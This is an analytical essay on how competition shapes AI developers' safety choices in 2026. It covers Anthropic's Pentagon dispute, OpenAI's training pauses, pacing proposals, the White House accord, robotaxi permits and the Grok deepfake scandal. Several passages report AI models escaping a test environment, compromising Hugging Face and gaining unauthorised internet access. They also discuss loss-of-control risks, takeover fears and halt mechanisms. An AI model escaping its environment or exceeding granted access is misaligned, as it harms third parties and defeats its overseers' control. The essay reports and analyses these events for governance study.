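The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but decided that motive didn't matter. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using an old version indefinitely. This reasoning could apply to any developer that trains its own models. Bot Mutiny reports that Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label.

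On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would rehear the case, based on three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the government. A victory would remove the label, but the department still wouldn't have to buy Claude.

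### What the refusal cost

| Business at risk | Size | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the department | Up to $200 million over two years | The department replaced Claude by October |
| Other federal agencies | Unknown | At least eight ordered an end to its use, and Lin blocked those orders |
| A partner serving the Food and Drug Administration | A contract worth millions of dollars a year | The partner switched to a rival's model for that work |
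| Military contractors and related customers | 50–100% of their spending with Anthropic | Lin blocked the wider ban before its full effect |
| Other business customers | More than 100 contacted Anthropic with concerns | Unknown how many left |

The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.5% of Anthropic's annualised revenue of $19 billion in early March. Anthropic had already given up more money over a different restriction. Amodei wrote that it lost several hundred million dollars in revenue by refusing to serve companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

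The government's punishment threatened to cost Anthropic far more than the agreement was worth. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would have been 20 times the most the agreement could bring in each year. Anthropic was asking for protection, so it had a reason to forecast the worst, but the government offered no evidence against the forecast. The D.C. Circuit, however, described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" when it refused to suspend the department's measures in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

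The designation also hurt other suppliers. Trade groups told Lin's court that their members had lost contracts and could keep selling to the military only by rebuilding products that used Claude. After the September ruling, lawyers suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that can legally use Claude for unrelated work may still decide that keeping separate AI systems is too much trouble, so Anthropic could lose more business than the designation itself requires.

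OpenAI won its agreement immediately, but replacing Claude took the department about seven months. Goldman cites a *Washington Post* report that Maven, a targeting system built by the software company Palantir, used Claude to help choose targets in Iran. According to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), Michael told reporters that the military had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models by 10 September. By early October it had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

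Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok, xAI's model, faster than both. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Both men had reasons to describe the switch as a success. An official who pays for Claude with their own money told Vincent that 20 minutes with it at home could replace four hours on government systems. But the official attributed the difference to features missing from the government systems, such as the ability to build AI agents, so this doesn't show that Claude is better than the models that replaced it.

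Anthropic would probably have lost some of this work even without the dispute. Michael told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake and that the department wanted several suppliers in any case.

### What Anthropic may have gained

Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $14 billion to $19 billion, or 36%, in the two weeks before Goldman's article of 5 March. If people who admired the refusal accounted for 2% of that increase and kept paying, they would have replaced the $100 million a year from the Pentagon agreement. They would have had to account for 40% of the increase to make up for a loss of $2 billion a year. Whether the refusal paid off therefore depends heavily on how much of the threatened punishment the courts prevented.

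The increase is poor evidence that people were rewarding Anthropic for its principles. It probably began before the refusal, and Goldman attributes Anthropic's growth partly to demand for its programming models. Annualised figures also exaggerate short bursts of spending, because they treat a customer who pays for one month and then cancels as if they had paid for a year.

Anthropic kept growing after the dispute. But the agreement could have added at most $25 million, or 0.15%, to its $16.8 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so total revenue can't show whether other customers made up for losing the agreement. First-time buyers' preference for Anthropic, described in the previous section, is more direct evidence, because it may partly reflect the contrast over military contracts.

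Anthropic's valuation also rose, which the government cited as evidence that its actions had done the company little harm. Lin replied that the increase reflected the protection her injunction provided. Investors may have admired the refusal, but they were also valuing a fast-growing company that the court had shielded from most of the punishment.

The refusal won Anthropic support from its rivals' employees. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief on its side in the D.C. Circuit, and 38 employees of major AI companies supported it in California. AI developers compete for researchers, so this goodwill could help Anthropic recruit, though signing a brief is much easier than changing jobs. Giving in could also have driven away some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic told the department that dropping the limits would undermine the company's founding purpose,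 which was presumably why some employees had joined.

### Why another company might fare worse

A developer with annual revenue of $300 million would have lost a third of it if it had lost a contract worth $100 million a year, and might have given in before a court could help. Anthropic could afford to wait 27 days for an injunction and to keep paying lawyers in two courts for months afterwards.

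Anthropic also had technology that the government still wanted, which gave it more to bargain with than a company with a weaker model would have had. In April, weeks after the designation, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model it was offering for defence against cyberattacks. According to press reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA began using it.

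In this case, Claude's capabilities made it easier for Anthropic to hold to an ethical limit, but they didn't save the contract. The department had praised those capabilities and still replaced Claude, partly because several rivals had models that were good enough.

The dispute shows that a strong developer can refuse a powerful customer and keep growing, but not whether Anthropic would have grown faster if it had agreed. A better estimate of the cost would compare military contractors with similar companies that do no government work. Suppose contractors' spending on Claude rose by 40% in the six months after the refusal while the other companies' spending doubled. The contractors would be spending 30% less than if they had kept pace, a loss that Anthropic's rising total revenue would hide.

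## What developers did when rivals pressed ahead

Anthropic's refusal in the Pentagon dispute lost it a customer but didn't slow its research. Developers have also adopted policies that could slow them down, promising to hold back a dangerous model until it has adequate safeguards. If only relative capability mattered, a developer would drop such a promise as soon as a rival went ahead without one. All three leading developers have allowed for that possibility in their policies. Yet OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced work twice in 2026, with no agreement that its rivals would do the same.

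### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the capabilities the company considers dangerous and the safeguards each requires. In April 2025 OpenAI added that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Before doing so, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause.

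In May 2025 Anthropic still required safeguards before releasing a model with dangerous capabilities. A footnote allowed the company to lower them if another developer reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the danger and pressed the US government to regulate.

Anthropic went further in February 2026 by publishing version 3.0 of its policy. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* sums up the change by saying that Anthropic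 no longer promises to withhold a potentially unsafe model if someone else has already released one. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors".

Google DeepMind's condition is broader. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of the measures in its Frontier Safety Framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones (Google DeepMind, 2025). It reasoned that some measures do little good unless everyone takes them. ConductAtlas, which summarises companies' policies, reports the same reasoning about Google's security measures: protecting one model from thieves is of limited use if they can steal an equally dangerous one elsewhere.

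These clauses fit a stag hunt better than a race in which moving faster is always the best choice. In a stag hunt, each developer prefers to be careful as long as the others are. OpenAI's fourth condition goes further by committing the company to stay safer than a careless rival and accept some disadvantage.

That condition may be easy to meet, though. If a rival with safeguards worth 4 out of 10 releases a dangerous model, OpenAI could lower its own from 9 to 5 and still be more protective. The main constraint would then be its promise not to raise the overall risk, and OpenAI decides for itself whether an adjustment would raise it.

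A second careless developer adds more to some risks than to others. A criminal who can already get help with a cyberattack from one unguarded model gains little from another that is equally capable. But if one model has a 10% chance of escaping control, adding a second with the same independent chance raises the chance that at least one escapes to 19%. A rival's carelessness is therefore a better excuse for relaxing limits on misuse than for relaxing precautions against losing control.

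Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum over military use. Within one week, Anthropic had loosened a promise that could slow it down and kept two limits, which lost it a contract. This suggests that it worried more about falling behind its rivals than about losing one customer, though it must have been preparing the policy for some time.

### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, and AI companies start to compete on safety as a result. This is his answer to the objection that a careful company only handicaps itself. If rivals copy a constraint, the developer that adopted it first is soon no longer at a disadvantage, and the constraint becomes something close to a common rule that nobody had to negotiate.

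The spread of safety policies gives this argument some support. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, credits Anthropic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* with publishing the first such policy, in September 2023. In May 2024, Google DeepMind became the third company to adopt one, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* in the newsletter frontierrisk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with published policies.

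Anthropic can't take all the credit, because METR introduced the idea in 2023, before any company tried it, and the other developers may have been responding to METR or to governments. A company also gives up little by publishing a policy until the policy forces it to delay something. Companies have since gained a legal reason to keep their policies. In 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices meet new requirements in California and the European Union, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

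Rivals can copy a weaker policy just as they copied a stronger one. GovAI worried that other companies would use Anthropic's version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, although it also thought honesty about limits was better than promises a company wouldn't keep. By the end of August, neither of Anthropic's two main rivals had done this. OpenAI left its promise to pause in place, and in April Google DeepMind added a new set of capability levels to track and a stricter security standard. The newsletter frontierrisk judged Google DeepMind's changes an improvement overall, but criticised the framework for still relying on the company's own judgement.

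### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and code. Separately, on 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)).

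On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited both developments as signs of growing risk. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold, as did many experiments involving Astra (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

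OpenAI's two-week pause in frontier model training came at a commercially awkward time. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes investors' disappointment with OpenAI's growth. OpenAI's revenue had risen 18% in a quarter to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter was more than $11.5 billion, so a company that cared only about catching up would have had good reason to keep training.

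In a second, broader pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

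So far there is little sign that OpenAI lost ground. It had released GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, about five weeks after announcing the slowdown. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it lacked the computing power to meet high demand. GPT-6.2 Astra later roughly matched Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic's lead among Ramp's business customers began in April, before either pause.

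The full effect of the August pause on OpenAI's competitive position may not be visible yet. Liu reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected the pause to affect later releases rather than the next one. If the largest training run would have produced a much better model, customers would notice the delay only when that model was due. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, reports that OpenAI itself has described its pause as a competitive disadvantage.

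Gan's model of the race gives a rough estimate of how much the pauses could have hurt OpenAI. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If OpenAI had made no progress during that time, its chance of winning the prize in a race between three equal developers would have fallen from 33.3% to about 31.9%. Its expected payoff would have fallen by about 2%, before counting any reduction in danger. The real delay was probably shorter, because the August pause covered only part of the company's work.

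Permanent safeguards could slow OpenAI more than the pauses. Liu reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring models during training and testing adds about 20% to the computing power this work uses. With a fixed amount of computing power, OpenAI could do 100/120, or 83%, as much of it. Over a year, it would lose two months of this work, compared with less than one month for both pauses. Other research doesn't need this monitoring, so the company as a whole would lose less.

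OpenAI also had selfish reasons to pause. Its models had attacked another company, and another incident could bring lawsuits or a government order to stop. Liu also quotes some online commenters who said "paused for safety" could become a standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily tell why a developer has paused.

Anthropic didn't follow OpenAI's example in August. It said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might make a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Developers had copied one another's policy documents fairly readily, but Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, didn't copy the first expensive action taken under one of those policies.

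### Amodei's plan for a slower race

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei urged every developer to act as though the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. He feared that a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He also wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors.

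Amodei thinks that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Current models can, so he wants to use the extra time to study them. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
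2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. That step exposes the company to scrutiny but doesn't require it to slow down. The limits on speed come in the second step, when other developers would have to accept them too. Amodei's position therefore resembles the rival clauses, because he is willing to limit the pace of development if others do.

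Altman and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is also a leading developer, endorsed the essay the same day. Musk wrote "Dario is right," according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development and promised similar outside oversight at OpenAI. In January, Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already backed a joint pause.

Altman's promise looks like an example of the race to the top, since OpenAI adopted its rival Anthropic's idea within hours. The evaluators are supposed to have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). How much of the idea OpenAI has copied will depend on whether they can see unreleased models and report problems without the company's approval.

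Amodei wants to slow down only if it can be done "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Anthropic had argued separately that democracies must lead in developing AI. President Trump said "Whoever wins AI wins" when reporters asked him about a slowdown, which was a blunter statement of the capability-only view.

How much time this limit allows depends on how far ahead American developers are and how much Chinese developers depend on them. Suppose the Americans are six months ahead and slow to half speed. If Chinese developers don't slow down, they catch up in a year, and the Americans gain only six extra months for safety work. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that Chinese developers would slow down too, because the American models available to learn from or steal would be less capable. If they slowed by a quarter, the lead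 would last two years and the Americans would gain a full year. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two".

A slowdown limited by fear of falling behind China could also leave most of the original danger in place. In the project's worked example, from which Gan took the 75% chance of disaster, strict American regulation cuts the risk only to about 40% if the country is to stay ahead of China. Gan's common rule cuts it to 6%, but that model leaves out any competitor outside the agreement.

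Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei doesn't fully support his claims about the danger of a Chinese lead. A slightly better model doesn't automatically produce military domination, which also depends on things such as factories, energy and alliances. If a small lead matters less than Amodei fears, American developers have more room to slow down.

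Amodei similarly argues that slowing self-improving AI from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" under an international speed limit would mean giving up little strategic advantage. He considers such a limit the hardest kind of agreement to reach, harder than a ban on narrow uses such as making biological weapons, or than a requirement to test models before release.

Critics also questioned the timing of his call for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader gains from a rule that slows everyone equally, because its rivals need longer to close the gap. That could explain Anthropic's support, but it explains OpenAI's less well, since OpenAI was behind in revenue.

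By mid-November, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. These releases are consistent with Amodei's essay, in which he wrote that pacing wouldn't mean halting progress. OpenAI has also proposed rules that would bind its rivals. In September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of their most advanced reinforcement learning before continuing it. Its later proposal would set successive capability thresholds and require every developer to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. OpenAI left the exact thresholds open.

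### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page agreement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. They agreed that developers of the most advanced models should have four layers of protection:

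- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord creates no legal requirements, though its measures could later be turned into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

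Gan's model predicts that the accord won't slow the race, because the signatories accepted no limit on speed. The accord also does little to help developers see one another's progress, which Fudenberg and Koh found can be necessary for pacing to last. The auditors examine a company's safety controls and report to its own board. A rival wouldn't learn from those reports whether the company was training a much stronger model in secret.

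The outside audits could still catch faults that a company had missed or preferred to ignore. The accord covers the right problem, since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed, the company was nine days into its second pause. It had stopped its most advanced training without any such agreement requiring it to.

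### Words and costly actions

Calls for a slowdown are weak evidence of what a developer will do, because developers that don't intend to slow down can easily make them too. Suppose half of all developers would give up speed for safety, and that 95% of them would endorse slower development, as would 80% of the others. An endorsement then raises the chance that a developer would give up speed for safety only from 50% to 54%. Pausing training after an incident would be stronger evidence if, say, 30% of the developers willing to give up speed would do it but only 5% of the others would. A pause would then raise the chance from 50% to 86%.

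An action is therefore stronger evidence the more it costs and the fewer other reasons a company has for taking it:

| Action | Cost to the company | Other possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing slower development | Almost none | Good publicity |
| Signing the White House accord | Paying for audits | The president's goodwill |
| Admitting outside evaluators | Some loss of secrecy | Reassuring customers and regulators |
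| OpenAI's delayed share offering | Later access to new money | Disappointing revenue growth |
| OpenAI's pauses | Up to 25 days of progress on some models | Fixing dangerous security faults |

According to ABC News, OpenAI said it would hold off on going public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts. The pauses are the best evidence in the table that a developer will slow down without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But OpenAI paused only after its models had escaped its control, when carrying on would have been risky for the company too. A pause prompted by a danger only to outsiders would be stronger evidence of its willingness to protect them.

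### Staff who object

Developers also have to retain the researchers who build their models, many of whom want a slower race. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, saw competition as the obstacle to restraint and wrote that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down by itself.

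Resigning is a bigger sacrifice for an employee than signing a statement. According to The Times of Israel, Jacob Coxon trained models at OpenAI, then moved to Anthropic in 2026 because he considered it more cautious. He left Anthropic in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit OpenAI and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

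Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon's public warning, so the resignation may have influenced him, but it probably wasn't the main cause. Anthropic had already called for slower development in June, Altman had raised the idea in July, and Amodei's essay gives other reasons for acting.

Coxon's career shows how a reputation for caution can help a developer recruit from a rival, and how that recruit may leave if the developer disappoints him. One case can't show how common this is. A better test would be whether researchers with several job offers accept lower pay to work for the developer they consider safest, and whether more of them leave after a developer weakens its safety policy.

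If research output is proportional to the number of researchers, a developer that pauses for two weeks, or about 4% of a year, loses as much output as it would with 4% fewer researchers for a year. A short pause could therefore make up for the lost research even if it kept only 4% of researchers from leaving.

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged employees who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. If enough of them left, a developer would have to change course or continue without them. But if only the most cautious left, the company would lose the people most likely to object to a dangerous decision, and most of its research could continue.

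Employees may also have less bargaining power as AI takes over more of their work. If AI did half of a developer's research, losing 4% of its researchers would reduce its output by only about 2%, and a two-week pause would have to prevent twice as many departures to make up for the lost time. The July statement warned that companies believed they could be close to automating AI research altogether.

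## When permission to operate decides who gains

Most AI developers can sell a model first and answer to regulators later. But a driverless taxi company in California needs a permit before it carries passengers, and the state can suspend that permit in a day. Driverless cars are therefore the clearest example of how competition changes when a regulator decides who may sell.

### Cruise and Waymo

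In August 2023 California let Cruise, owned by General Motors (GM), and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. Sixteen months later GM gave up on robotaxis. By November 2026 Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. When Cruise's staff met officials the next day, they played a video of the crash but didn't mention the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it hadn't seen that part of the video, while Cruise said it had played the whole thing. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that a poor internet connection may have interrupted the video, and that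 staff who knew about the dragging had relied on the video to show it.

On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test cars without a driver. Its main grounds were that the cars weren't safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that the DMV objected to both the danger and Cruise's failure to disclose full details of the crash. Within days Cruise had stopped running driverless cars everywhere else too, to "earn public trust", according to *GM’s Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles* (Hull and Welch, 2023).

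Losing its permits did Cruise far more damage than the fines. The company paid $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency and $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of filing a false report. Together that is about $2.1 million, or 0.02% of the more than $10 billion GM spent on Cruise. GM had called Cruise a "giant growth opportunity" (Autoblog, 2023), and GM's chief executive had forecast that it could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030.

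When GM stopped funding Cruise, its robotaxi business, in December 2024, it cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. Cruise's suspension had made both problems worse. Waymo grew from about 10,000 rides a week in spring 2023 to 150,000 in autumn 2024, and for much of that time Cruise carried no passengers in driverless cars.

### Safety, candour or a better car?

Waymo has also lost part of its permission to operate. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a construction closure on Highway 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways on 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that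 the DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier fixes. Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in other states as well. This was its second freeway halt of the year, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). But Waymo kept driving on city streets, and *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that it had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas.

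Waymo's overall safety record didn't prevent the ban. Fortune reported that the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. An average can hide a fault in one kind of driving. Suppose Waymo's cars drove 5% of their miles on freeways and were twice as dangerous there as human drivers. They would still have 82% fewer crashes overall if they had 92% fewer on other roads.

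In August 2023, two months before the pedestrian's injury, California had already restricted Cruise once, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine. The three restrictions can be compared:

| Restriction | Worst injury in the incident | Did the DMV accuse the company of misleading it? | What the company lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, August 2023 | Minor | No | Half its fleet in San Francisco |
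| Cruise, October 2023 | Serious | Yes | All driverless operation in the state |
| Waymo, November 2026 | None | No | Freeway driving |

The DMV took away part of the service when it was worried only about the driving, and all of it when it also believed that the company had misled it. Candour plausibly matters because a regulator can limit a restriction to the faulty part only if it trusts the company's account of what went wrong. But the October crash also caused the only serious injury of the three, so these cases can't show how much of the difference was due to candour.

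Safety and technical ability are even harder to separate. A driverless car's job includes avoiding pedestrians, so a safer car is also a more capable one. A better car and an owner willing to keep paying for it may explain why Waymo grew, but they don't explain why Cruise's business stopped on 24 October. It stopped because the state barred Cruise from selling its service after a crash that hurt someone who wasn't a customer, not because passengers had found a better service.

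### Grok stays on sale

xAI's chatbot Grok needed no permit. In late 2025 and early 2026, people on Musk's social network X could give it a photo of a real person and have it undress them. At least 23,000 of the resulting images were sexual images of children, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. She cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year.

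Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026 and restored access within about three weeks, after X promised better safeguards. Also in January, the British media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). The European Commission also opened an investigation, under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok.

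The investigations have moved slowly. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that sexualised images were still available despite the company's promises. Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its investigation in mid-October, and the Commission's case was undecided when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December. Lawsuits in the United States could also be expensive. One complaint Vergnolle cites alleges that xAI failed to use the industry's standard safeguards.

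The European Commission has fined X €120 million, but for a different offence. After a two-year investigation, it found that X's blue checkmarks, which people can buy, misled other users about who was trustworthy. In September 2026 the US Justice Department backed X's attempt to have the fine annulled (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). A regulator that wants to punish a developer may therefore also have to resist the developer's home government.

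Grok's business customers don't seem to have left. The share of businesses in Ramp's records paying SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, rose by about half in October 2026. The Pentagon announced in January, at the height of the scandal, that Grok would join its GenAI.mil platform, and by September people were using Grok in the targeting system that had relied on Claude. These buyers may have disapproved of the images, but Grok hadn't harmed them. Ramp's records don't cover ordinary users, some of whom may have left.

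The scandal may even have helped X. Vergnolle cites a *Le Monde* report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. Nobody has proved this, but if the attention from a scandal is worth more than the customers it drives away, carelessness can be profitable until a regulator acts.

Suspending a product during an investigation can cost a company more than a fine at the end. Suppose a product earns $20 million a month and an investigation takes a year. If the regulator suspends sales at the start, the company loses $240 million, even if it did nothing wrong. If the regulator leaves the product on sale and there is a 50% chance of a $200 million fine at the end, the expected cost is $100 million. Suspension also gives the company a reason to cooperate, because it loses money every month until the investigation ends, whereas a company that can keep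 selling gains from delay.

Europe has since made its rules on such images more explicit by banning AI tools that undress people. The ban took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that a new rule will help much if regulators don't enforce the existing ones.

### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act also sets rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers that sign the code can use it to show they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign must show compliance some other way and can expect more questions.

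Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

The Commission couldn't have fined Meta in the first year after it refused to sign the code, because it had no power to fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. It can now fine them up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, but only for breaking the Act, not for refusing to sign the code. It has had this power for only four months, and its case over blue checkmarks took two years. Meta's refusal also didn't keep it out of the voluntary White House accord of September 2026.

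xAI signed the safety chapter about five months before Grok's images spread across X, and a customer who took that signature as proof of care would have been badly misled. The chapter names mainly catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a developer can sign it sincerely and still neglect a more ordinary harm.

### Three bills in Congress

By December 2026 members of Congress had proposed three laws for the most capable models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block a dangerous model, and none would override stronger state laws, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They differ in how far the sale of an ordinary new model would depend on its safety:

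| Bill | What a new model needs | Who checks it | Would its sale depend on safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standard to meet | Independent organisations | Only if the government steps in to block it |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Independent organisations | Yes, always |
| SAFE AI Act | To meet safety standards set by the government | Government evaluators inside the company | Yes, and the Commerce Secretary could block it |

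Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies mainly on disclosure. The version she introduced in July would require large developers to have an independent audit every year, and every developer of frontier models to publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks by the time of its release, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Customers and courts could use that information, but a developer with an unflattering report could usually keep selling.

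Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to California's permits for driverless cars. Hashim and his co-authors think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. In June, an executive order set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, ArcaMax reported. Developers can legally ignore those reviews, which they could not do under the Act.

The SAFE AI Act reaches furthest into a company's work. Its evaluators would test models both before the company used them internally and before it sold them, and the government could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grew. Developers would also be liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. The sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, want civil penalties for violations and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For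 Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. At the pace of 2026, developers would release several generations of models in that time.

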